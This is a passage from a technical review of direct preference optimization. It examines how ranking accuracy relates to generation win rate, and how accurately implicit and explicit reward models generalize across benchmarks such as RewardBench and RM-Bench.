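Each win rate is based on 500 judgments, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and ranking accuracy rose only modestly in this single run. The exact turning point is therefore uncertain, but the rise and fall of the win rate is well supported. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar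 method with a hinge loss), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The 6.9B models with the weakest KL constraint wrote their best summaries after only a quarter of an epoch. The win rate fell less with IPO than with the other methods, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline.

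### Changing the weight of the reference model

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference log-ratio $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta+\gamma\beta c)\big],\qquad h_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the chosen response's lead under the policy, and $c$ is the rejected response's lead under the reference model. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO. At $\gamma=0$ the loss does not include the reference model, although training still starts from it. At $\gamma=2$ the reference model's preference has twice the weight it has in ordinary DPO.

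In the earlier worked pair, the rejected response starts 20 nats ahead. With $\beta=0.1$ and three of four raters preferring the chosen response, the three settings compare as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Loss at the start | Highest loss with a correct ranking | Chosen response's lead at the optimum, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.127 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.018 | −29 |

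At $\gamma=0$ the optimal policy follows the majority of raters, whereas at $\gamma=2$ it widens the rejected response's lead from 20 nats to 29, even though most raters prefer the other response. The settings also give different pairs the larger gradient weight. At $\gamma=2$ the worked pair starts with a weight of 0.12, while a pair that the reference ranks correctly by 20 nats starts with 0.88. These weights are reversed at $\gamma=0$. The later method HyPO effectively uses $\gamma=0$ for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly and $\gamma=1$ for the rest.

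Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The pattern across these models resembled the one within a single run: higher ranking accuracy went with a higher win rate among models whose weights had stayed near the reference, but with a lower win rate among those whose weights had moved far from it. The two measures changed in the same direction only for $\gamma\ge 1.25$, where the reference counts for more than it does in ordinary DPO. The paper describes these models both as the best for each $\gamma$ and as trained to convergence over five epochs. The difference matters because most Pythia runs began to overfit after the first epoch.

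Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far from the reference damages writing abilities the model learned in pretraining. For small $\gamma$, a more specific explanation may be response length. If raters are evenly split, the loss at $\gamma=0$ is lowest when both responses have the same total probability, regardless of length. The chosen response is usually longer, so the policy has to make long text far more likely than the reference did.

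Meng and colleagues tested a closely related loss by removing length normalization from SimPO, their method that uses no reference model. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. In the Mistral setting that follows Zephyr's recipe, the length-controlled win rate was 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, though the raw win rates were about equal. When training started from Mistral 7B Instruct, both win rates were lower than DPO's. Nobody has checked whether the Pythia models also wrote long, repetitive text, and comparing the lengths of their responses would be an easy test.

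### Classifying pairs and writing responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, provides the clearest evidence that ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text can diverge. It compares two ways of using the same preference data. Offline training fits the policy directly to a fixed set of pairs, as DPO normally does. Online training first fits a preference model to those pairs. The current policy then generates new pairs throughout training, and the preference model labels them.

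The researchers kept the rest of the set-up as similar as possible. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model relabelled every pair in place of human raters. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, and the policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The golden model compared the policies' responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy.

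Online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. It did so even though the researchers tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for offline training and kept the online settings fixed.

Offline policies were better at classification, however. They ordered 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%. The accuracy estimates used 256 pairs, too few to distinguish a score just under 50% from guessing. The preference model that guided online training ordered 70–90% of its training pairs correctly. Training with this model therefore improved the online policy's writing without making the policy a good classifier, at least on the original pairs.

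Tang and colleagues classify pairs by the difference in log-ratios between policy and reference, so they measure reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy. The DPO and IPO losses act most directly on reward accuracy, yet among the offline policies alone, they found that even this had little correlation with the quality of the text, as measured by win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same with larger models and a different judge. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward and the training loss both had little or no correlation with win rate.

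### Matching the reward to the policy's likelihood

One possible explanation is that DPO trains a reward that differs from average log-probability, the quantity that guides generation. Meng and colleagues found that the two ranked responses in the same order on only about half of the UltraFeedback training pairs, roughly what two unrelated rankings would give. SimPO uses average log-probability as its reward, so the two rankings match.

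Models trained with SimPO also wrote better responses than DPO models, according to AlpacaEval 2. Their length-controlled win rates were between 3.8 and 6.4 points higher in four settings based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The matching orders are not the only possible cause, because SimPO also adds a target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Setting the margin to zero leaves the orders matched, but it cut the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% in the Zephyr-style Mistral setting, where DPO's was 15.1%. In the Mistral Instruct setting, it cut the win rate from 32.1% to 30.9%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. Matching the orders, normalizing for length and dropping the reference model together therefore account for about a quarter of the gain in the Zephyr-style setting and most of it in the Instruct setting.

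The target margin also provides a direct test of ranking accuracy, because SimPO's reward accuracy is the same as its length-normalized ranking accuracy. As Meng and colleagues increased the margin, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of the generated responses rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen responses also fell, and the researchers suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

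### Why the two can come apart

Ranking accuracy weights every pair in the dataset equally, however unlikely the policy is to write either response, whereas win rate weights each response by how often the policy writes it. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) bases its account of preference learning on this difference. Zhang and Ranganath also worked on the ranking-accuracy study with Chen.

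Suppose a policy writes good answers to a prompt 60% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. Good answers beat the baseline in 70% of comparisons and poor ones in 30%, so the win rate is 54%. The training data contain one pair for this prompt, written by other models in a style that the policy almost never uses. Training corrects the policy's ranking of this pair and, as a side effect, makes good and poor answers equally common. Ranking accuracy on the prompt rises from 0% to 100%, while the win rate falls to 50%.

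Any particular long response is improbable, even one that the policy does write. The chosen response in the worked pair has a log-probability of −120, or a probability of about one in $10^{52}$, so users would not notice the direct effect of changing its rank relative to another such response. They would notice a difference only if the update also changed the probability of other text. The policy is more likely to learn something about its usual output from a pair that resembles that output.

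Many preference pairs don't resemble the text that the trained model generates. The original DPO procedure draws both responses from the reference model. However, *DCRM* (2025) lists the common version of UltraFeedback among datasets that pair responses from different models, regardless of which policy will train on them. Chen and colleagues' Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses come from chatbots, including a 52-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses first would have reduced the mismatch but not removed it.

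Tang and colleagues tested several explanations that involve the data. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little on three of the four tasks, although the policy saw the same pairs as the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs can be slightly out of date but not much. They also trained the starting model offline on responses written by policies from the end of online training. Those policies had high win rates, but training on their responses improved the model only slightly. Generating pairs close to what the starting policy itself would write helped more.

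Zhang and Ranganath argue that sampling pairs once, even from the starting policy, is not enough, because the pairs go out of date as training changes the policy. They also show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even if fresh pairs are sampled throughout training. The loss measures how well the policy's margin predicts the raters' votes. If three of four raters prefer a response and the margin is 3, reducing the margin to 1.1 lowers the expected loss from 0.80 to 0.56 but shifts probability back toward the less preferred response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that lowering the loss raises expected reward.

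Fully online training needs a judge throughout, which makes it expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate a batch of response pairs from the current model before training and mix them with existing data. The usefulness of fresh samples also depends on the quality of their labels. *CroCo* (2026) reports that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the labels came from a separate reward model. It attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used that model only once, to label a fixed dataset. This limits how far Tang and colleagues' result extends. Their online policies also trained against an imperfect preference model, but that model had learned from the golden model's labels on the same task. Some alignment runs avoid a separate reward model by using DPO's implicit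 reward to label responses, but they inherit the implicit reward's errors.

### What the correlations show about cause

The early rise in both ranking accuracy and win rate in Chen and colleagues' first experiment is weak evidence that one causes the other. Both start low and improve with training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Their later divergence is more informative because it shows that better ranking does not always produce better text.

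Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between reward accuracy and win rate among IPO-trained models of the same size. Across sizes, models with higher accuracy had slightly higher win rates, entirely because larger models both fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries.

Varying $\gamma$ gives better evidence than comparing checkpoints because researchers set $\gamma$ directly, so if the win rate changes with it, either $\gamma$ or chance is responsible. But $\gamma$ also changes how far the model moves from its reference and which pairs contribute most to the gradient, and it may change the length of responses. Any of these could affect the win rate even if ranking accuracy has no effect. Varying SimPO's target margin has the same problem.

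The experiments support the narrower conclusion that high accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generation. Online policies produced better responses than offline ones while classifying the pairs no better than chance, and SimPO's win rate fell while its ranking of held-out pairs improved. Correcting rankings may still improve generation when everything else stays the same. To test that, researchers would need models that differ in ranking accuracy but match in KL divergence from the reference model and in response length.

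These measurements date from 2024 and mostly used models that were small even then, but later work still relies on them. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main way to track training because measuring win rates repeatedly is resource-intensive. It cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. But their plots show distance between weights rather than KL divergence, and they give no threshold that would apply to another model. A developer can't tell from ranking accuracy alone when it has begun to diverge from win rate, so there is good reason to choose checkpoints by win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath advise.

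## Implicit and explicit reward models compared on held-out and shifted data

Although the policy's own rankings are often poor, its implicit reward works well on data like the training data. Lin and colleagues measured accuracies of 71–82% for the implicit reward on held-out pairs from the training source, about the same as for explicit reward models. On pairs from other sources, the implicit reward was usually a few percentage points less accurate than the explicit models.

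### Training both kinds of reward on the same data

Lin and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on three datasets separately, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. The datasets were UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two chatbots' answers.

They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training source and on five other datasets. Two of these were the training sets the model had not seen, and the others were Nectar (chat responses compared by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of human judgments of summaries. DPO used $\beta=0.03$, and each result is averaged over three random seeds. The table gives reward accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds for the shifted tests.

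| Model | Training data | Same source, implicit | Same source, explicit | Other sources, implicit | Other sources, explicit | Explicit lead on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 ± 0.7 | 64.1 ± 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 0.2 | 3.6 |
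| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 ± 1.4 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 ± 0.7 | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 ± 1.5 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 69.2 ± 0.3 | 2.8 |

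Averaged over the nine rows, explicit and implicit rewards both order about 77% of same-source pairs correctly. On other sources, the explicit models average 66.3% and the implicit rewards 63.5%. Some of this drop may be due to harder pairs or less consistent labels in the other datasets. The 2.8-point difference between explicit and implicit rewards is more informative because both were tested on the same pairs.

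Lin and colleagues report that the explicit model won 52% of the same-source comparisons and over 90% of the shifted ones. The 52% matches 14 wins out of 27, which would be one comparison for each combination of model, training set and seed. If so, the explicit model won at least 25 of 27 shifted comparisons, each averaged over five test sets, and the 90% figure is weaker evidence of how often it wins on any single dataset.

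They also report a mean loss of 3% and a maximum of 7% across all their shifted settings. The mean agrees with the table, but the table's largest lead is 4.9 points. The 7% may come from a result shown only in a chart, or it may be a relative loss, since 4.9 is about 7% of 68.1.

### Three points against seed variation

A 3-point lead is more than six times the typical variation between seeds, as the median standard deviation on the shifted tests is about 0.45 points. For Gemma 2B trained on Arena, the standard error of the 3.0-point lead is about 0.2 points. By an ordinary t-test, eight of the nine leads are larger than seed variation would readily explain, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. The exception is Gemma 7B trained on Arena, where the explicit model led by 1.0 point but its accuracy varied by 3.1 points between seeds.

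The implicit reward also varied more between seeds than the explicit one in seven of the nine rows. A developer who trains a single DPO model may therefore get an implicit reward that performs worse than the average in the table.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset doesn't predict which reward will be more accurate on other datasets. When Gemma 7B was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets. A developer choosing between them by validation accuracy would have picked the one that generalized worse.

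The choice of test sets adds uncertainty beyond seed variation. All nine rows use the same six datasets, so they are far from nine independent confirmations. Different test sets could change the average lead by more than a new seed would.

### Differences between test sets

The paper gives results for individual test sets only for Gemma 2B. The table shows the explicit model's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the implicit reward was more accurate. Bold numbers are for held-out pairs from the training source.

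| Training data | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −1.0 | **1.3** |
| HH-RLHF | 3.8 | **−0.3** | −0.1 | −1.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| UltraFeedback | **3.5** | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The explicit model won 11 of the 15 shifted comparisons. Its average lead was 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the same model in the three-seed results. Seed variation is too small to explain the difference. With Arena as the training data, for example, the lead was 0.8 points in one set of results and 3.0 in the other, but neither reward's accuracy varied by more than 0.3 points between seeds. The evidence that the explicit model is more accurate on shifted data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead.

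Lin and colleagues attribute the explicit model's large lead when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar to a heavy shift in both prompts and responses. But they also list HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback among the sources of Nectar's prompts. The explicit model's leads on Nectar after training on those two datasets, 5.0 and 4.3 points, are among the largest in the table. Unfamiliar responses may therefore matter more than unfamiliar prompts, although the leads on other test sets do not follow a simple pattern.

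### New prompts and new responses tested separately

Lin and colleagues ran two controlled tests with Gemma 2B to separate the two kinds of shift. To test the effect of new prompts, they trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of raters labelled all of these summaries, so a change of raters cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

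To test on new responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts but replaced the responses. One set of responses came from Llama 3 8B Instruct and another from a Llama 3 8B model after several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's procedure.

The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model under both shifts. These tests are cleaner than the comparison across datasets, but they used only the smallest model, which also had the largest average gap in the main experiment. The response test is also harder to interpret because, after training on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B's explicit reward already led by 2.7 points on the original validation pairs. Only a larger lead on the new responses would show that the implicit reward generalizes worse.

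Razin and colleagues later found that the explicit model did better than the implicit one on reworded responses but not on new subject matter, so a single figure for "shifted data" combines different effects.

### Learning rates, epochs and beta

The explicit reward models trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while DPO trained for two epochs at $1\times10^{-6}$. The comparison can still be fair, because the two methods may work best with different settings. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, and DPO's search covered more combinations because it also included $\beta$.

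In the published searches for Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, these choices had little effect on validation accuracy, which ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across six settings for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% across twelve settings for DPO. The chosen $\beta$ of 0.03 had no consistent advantage. With two epochs at the lower learning rate, accuracy was 80.5% at $\beta=0.03$ and 79.2% at $\beta=0.1$, but a third epoch reversed the order, to 79.7% and 80.4%. Multiplying every implicit reward by the same $\beta$ cannot change which response scores higher, so $\beta$ affects accuracy only through training.

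More seriously, the searches measured only same-source accuracy. Settings that score nearly the same on UltraFeedback could differ by several points on WebGPT or Nectar. For example, DPO's second epoch might help on held-out UltraFeedback pairs while making the reward more specific to that dataset. Testing this by scoring the one-epoch DPO models on the other datasets would take little compute. Lin and colleagues also reused the UltraFeedback settings when they trained on Arena and HH-RLHF, which are much smaller, and when they trained Mistral. They did the same for the explicit models, but this may not have hurt both methods equally.

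The starting models could matter too. Google had already trained the Gemma models on human preferences, so their weights contained some information about what raters like. An explicit reward model can use that information directly, whereas the implicit reward measures only how far DPO moves the probabilities from their starting values. Earlier preference training probably isn't the main explanation, because the Mistral model had only supervised fine-tuning and its implicit reward still trailed by an average of 3.2 points.

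### DPO models on RewardBench

*RewardBench* makes a broader but much less controlled comparison. Its main score covers 2,985 pairs in four areas: ordinary chat, chat with misleading answers, safety, and reasoning. A fifth section, Prior Sets, has about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others. For DPO models, the benchmark reports the reward accuracy of the implicit reward.

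The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the released models.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | Implicit | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Eurus RM 7B | Explicit | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
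| RM-Mistral 7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Starling RM 7B | Explicit | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 67.9 |

DPO models match trained classifiers on ordinary chat. On the harder chat pairs and on reasoning, scores vary within each group by more than any consistent difference between the groups. On safety, the 7B classifiers in the table score higher than the 7B DPO models. The gap is by far the clearest on Prior Sets, where DPO models are close to chance and good classifiers score around 70–75%.

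Most of this 20-point gap on RewardBench probably comes from differences in training data, not from the reward being implicit. Some of the classifiers had trained on the training splits of these same datasets. Starling had not, but its training data, Nectar, borrows prompts from HH-RLHF. When Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B's implicit reward trailed the explicit one by only 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 1.8 on summaries. Prior Sets includes versions of both datasets.

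Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma 2B models on the four main sections of RewardBench. The explicit reward model led by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 after training on UltraFeedback. But after training on Arena, the implicit reward led by 3.8 points, mostly because it scored 73.6% on reasoning, compared with 62.0% for the explicit model.

### Missing and mistaken reference models

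The accuracy of an implicit reward depends on the reference model used to compute it. When *RewardBench* scored 14 DPO models by the policy's probabilities alone, without the reference model, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Accuracy fell most on safety, by 10 to 49 points, but rose on reasoning for 11 of the models. Many of the reasoning pairs compare working code with a copy that differs by a token or two, and a language model may assign the working version a higher probability even without preference training.

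Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When the benchmark's developers substituted a similar model for the correct reference, accuracy fell to roughly chance. The log-ratio then includes every difference between the two reference models, and these differences can easily outweigh the changes DPO made.

This problem may affect some of the published scores, because developers don't always say which reference they used. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chat models are a likely case. Their accuracy on ordinary chat rose by 25 to 36 points when the benchmark left out the reference, while accuracy fell for the other 11 models. With the assumed reference, the 7B version scored only 53.6% on these chat pairs, which are easy. A released DPO model can therefore score poorly because its reference wasn't documented, rather than because it failed to learn preferences. Lin and colleagues avoided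 this problem by training the models themselves.

### A benchmark that favours the implicit reward

*RM-Bench* used larger models and found the opposite of Lin and colleagues' result. It compared 13B models from the Tulu 2.5 series trained on the same preference datasets, either with DPO or as classifiers. The implicit reward was more accurate than the classifier in all four cases when it was computed with the reference model.

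| Training data | Implicit | Explicit | Implicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 2.0 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 4.7 |
| Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 5.3 |

The average lead, 3.8 points, is slightly larger than the explicit model's lead in Lin and colleagues' main experiment. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only one model of each kind per dataset, with no repeats using new seeds. Still, it is hard to dismiss because the test pairs differ from ordinary preference data. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, and many of the rejected ones are wrong because of small factual, mathematical or coding errors.

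*RM-Bench* suggests that the implicit reward's advantage over the classifiers comes from the reference model, since the implicit reward scores below them when the reference model is removed. But DPO trains the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so removing the reference model would damage the reward whatever the reason for its advantage.

The average also hides differences in how the models respond to style. Tulu 2 DPO 13B scores 63.8%, slightly above the 62.8% of a 70B explicit reward model also trained on UltraFeedback. But when the incorrect answer is more elaborate, the DPO model scores 37.7% and the explicit model 45.4%. The DPO model makes up the difference when the correct answer is more elaborate. Which model is better in practice depends on how often the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one.

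Summaries of the field tend to leave out such exceptions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes generalization under distribution shift as a critical challenge for DPO's implicit reward and rates RLHF's generalization as strong. That rating overstates the results in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where explicit models averaged 66% accuracy on other datasets, less than 3 points above the implicit rewards.

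### Implicit rewards in newer benchmarks

Implicit rewards are less prominent in newer evaluations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly on picking the one good response out of four. None of the 21 highest-scoring models it lists is a DPO implicit reward; all are trained reward models or general language models used as judges. The benchmark can still score implicit rewards, and Gopalan and colleagues used it to compare DPO with AuxDPO. Some audits of reward models also still included DPO models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) had them among the 17 models it tested for bias against African American Language, and used RewardBench's code to compute their log-ratios.

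*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the most recent direct comparison. Its benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify the kind of answer a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to make a different response the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt specifies a precise legal definition, and another specifies an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community workshop.

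The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 series chose the better-suited response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO. With four responses to choose from, the explicit model chose the best one 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Both models build on Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhou and Li did not retrain them on matched data, so the form of the reward may not explain the whole 7-point gap on pairs. The test is also hard for explicit models, since even the best one Zhou and Li tried reached only 70% on pairs.

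No comparison with matched data and repeated seeds appears to exist for models much larger than 7B, and two sizes are too few to establish whether the gap closes with scale. The explicit model's average lead on other sources fell from 3.7 points for Gemma 2B to 1.4 for Gemma 7B, but it was 3.2 for Mistral 7B. The DPO versions of Tulu 2 improve steadily on RewardBench, from 71.7% at 7B to 76.1% at 70B, but there are no matching explicit models to compare them with.

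### How noisy labels shrink the gap

Disagreement among raters makes any difference between reward models look smaller. *RewardBench* puts the highest achievable accuracy on older human preference data, such as HH-RLHF, at 60–70%. Suppose a reward model agrees with the majority of possible raters on a share $a$ of pairs, and a share $e$ of the recorded labels contradict that majority at random. The measured accuracy is then

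$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

If a fraction $e$ of the test labels disagree with the majority preference, even a model that always agrees with the majority scores only $1-e$. If this ceiling is 70%, then $e=0.3$ and measured differences are only 40% of the true ones, so a 3-point lead would correspond to a 7.5-point lead in agreement with the majority. For example, after training on Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit and explicit rewards scored 52.4% and 54.2% on HH-RLHF. Corrected for a 70% ceiling, these scores become about 56% and 60%.

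The correction is rough because the ceiling is uncertain. Gemma 7B's implicit reward reached 75.3% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, above the supposed maximum. Label errors also may not be random. If raters tend to prefer longer answers and a reward model has learned the same bias, its measured accuracy rises. The correction would then exaggerate how well that model judges quality, and could reverse the order of two models that favour length to different degrees.

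## Why the implicit reward generalizes differently

Random labeling errors can hide a gap in accuracy between implicit and explicit rewards, but they cannot create one. When both rewards start from the same language model and minimize the same loss on the same pairs, the gap has to come from how each one computes a response's score. One explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Another is that the implicit reward depends too heavily on the exact words of a response. The second explanation fits the accuracy results better, though the difficulty of writing good answers may still help explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO.

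### Writing good answers and recognizing them

Many problems are easier to check than to solve, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is much faster than filling one in. A DPO-trained model uses the same probabilities to generate responses and to score them, so raising a response's implicit reward also makes the model more likely to write it. An explicit reward model only has to score responses. Lin and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues (2024) with the conjecture that generating preferred responses is harder than telling them apart from rejected ones. Razin and colleagues write that Singhal and colleagues (2024) hinted at the same idea.

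*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the observation that RLHF's reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so its labels for new responses add no information about raters. The paper proves that RLHF and direct training on the pairs lead to the same policy if optimization is exact and the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies can. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy model can represent the optimal policies.

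In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both to make the comparison fair. The offline version trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. This model ranked 25 sampled summaries for each prompt, and DPO then trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries more often, although both versions took the same number of gradient steps. Online training even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons, so the reward model had learned something from them that DPO had not.

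Two further experiments made other explanations less likely. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely raised the win rate, so the larger number of sampled pairs doesn't seem to explain why online training works. Online training also improved the DPO policy when a single model had written all the summaries in the comparisons, so the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on a more varied training set.

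Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from limited data. In the maze they describe, a learner can recognize a good route after a few examples, because it only needs the rule that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall. To produce a good route, it must know which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to find simple functions when those fit the data, so the reward model learns a fairly simple rule. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search all policies.

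DPO's implicit reward might seem to avoid this problem, because it too is a reward function. Swamy and colleagues argue that it does not, because the model builds this reward out of scores for individual tokens. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the score that an optimal policy gives to the next token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q^*(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a}\exp r(x,y)$$

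The sum runs over every response that could follow. An explicit reward model can process the whole response before scoring it, whereas the token scores behind an implicit reward must account for all the good and bad endings each token could lead to.

Their most direct evidence is the accuracy of three rewards on held-out comparisons. The explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by the sum of token log-probabilities without a reference model, and then DPO's reward, which includes the reference model. The same order emerged as $N$ increased when each reward was used to choose the best of $N$ sampled summaries.

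The hypothesis also predicts that online training has no advantage where checking is no easier than writing. When Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by only about one point. They also tried using ROUGE-L, a metric of how closely a summary's words follow a human-written one, as the reward, and online training brought no improvement. A scoring rule for ROUGE-L effectively has to contain the human-written summaries, and anyone who has those can copy them. An extra epoch of offline DPO did raise the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

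These predictions succeeded, but they concern the quality of policies rather than the accuracy of rewards, and the results have other possible explanations. An explicit reward model cannot predict human-written summaries outside its training data, so it may have been too inaccurate to help on the ROUGE-L task. Two-word summaries vary little in wording, so a reward that depends on exact words might also do well on them. Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries takes little capacity, but it doesn't measure how much capacity is needed to write them.

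### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues reject the generation-verification gap as an explanation of accuracy. Their first theorem covers tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward function a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Such a verifier ranks all pairs correctly.

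The proof constructs a policy whose implicit reward is a verifier. It multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones alone, and rescales everything to sum to one. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Rescaling can only lower the probabilities, so the total probability of a correct response satisfies

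$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

If the reference model almost never writes a correct answer, the new policy can still fail nearly every time, even when its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of writing a correct answer falls no faster than polynomially as the prompt gets longer. The implicit reward can rank every pair correctly even if training only multiplies that chance by a constant, which isn't enough to make an inefficient generator efficient.

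However, the constant can be very large. In the construction, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exactly $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and any other implicit reward with the same margin over all incorrect text would raise them at least as much.

| Margin divided by $\beta$ | Increase in the odds | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 22,000 times | about 2% |
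| 100 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ times | almost certain |

At $\beta=0.01$, a margin of 1 would therefore make this poor generator nearly perfect. The theorem still holds because correct ranking needs only a tiny margin. DPO also sets a weaker condition than the theorem's definition, since its loss compares each chosen response with one particular rejected response. The margin on that pair can be large even when the policy generates neither response.

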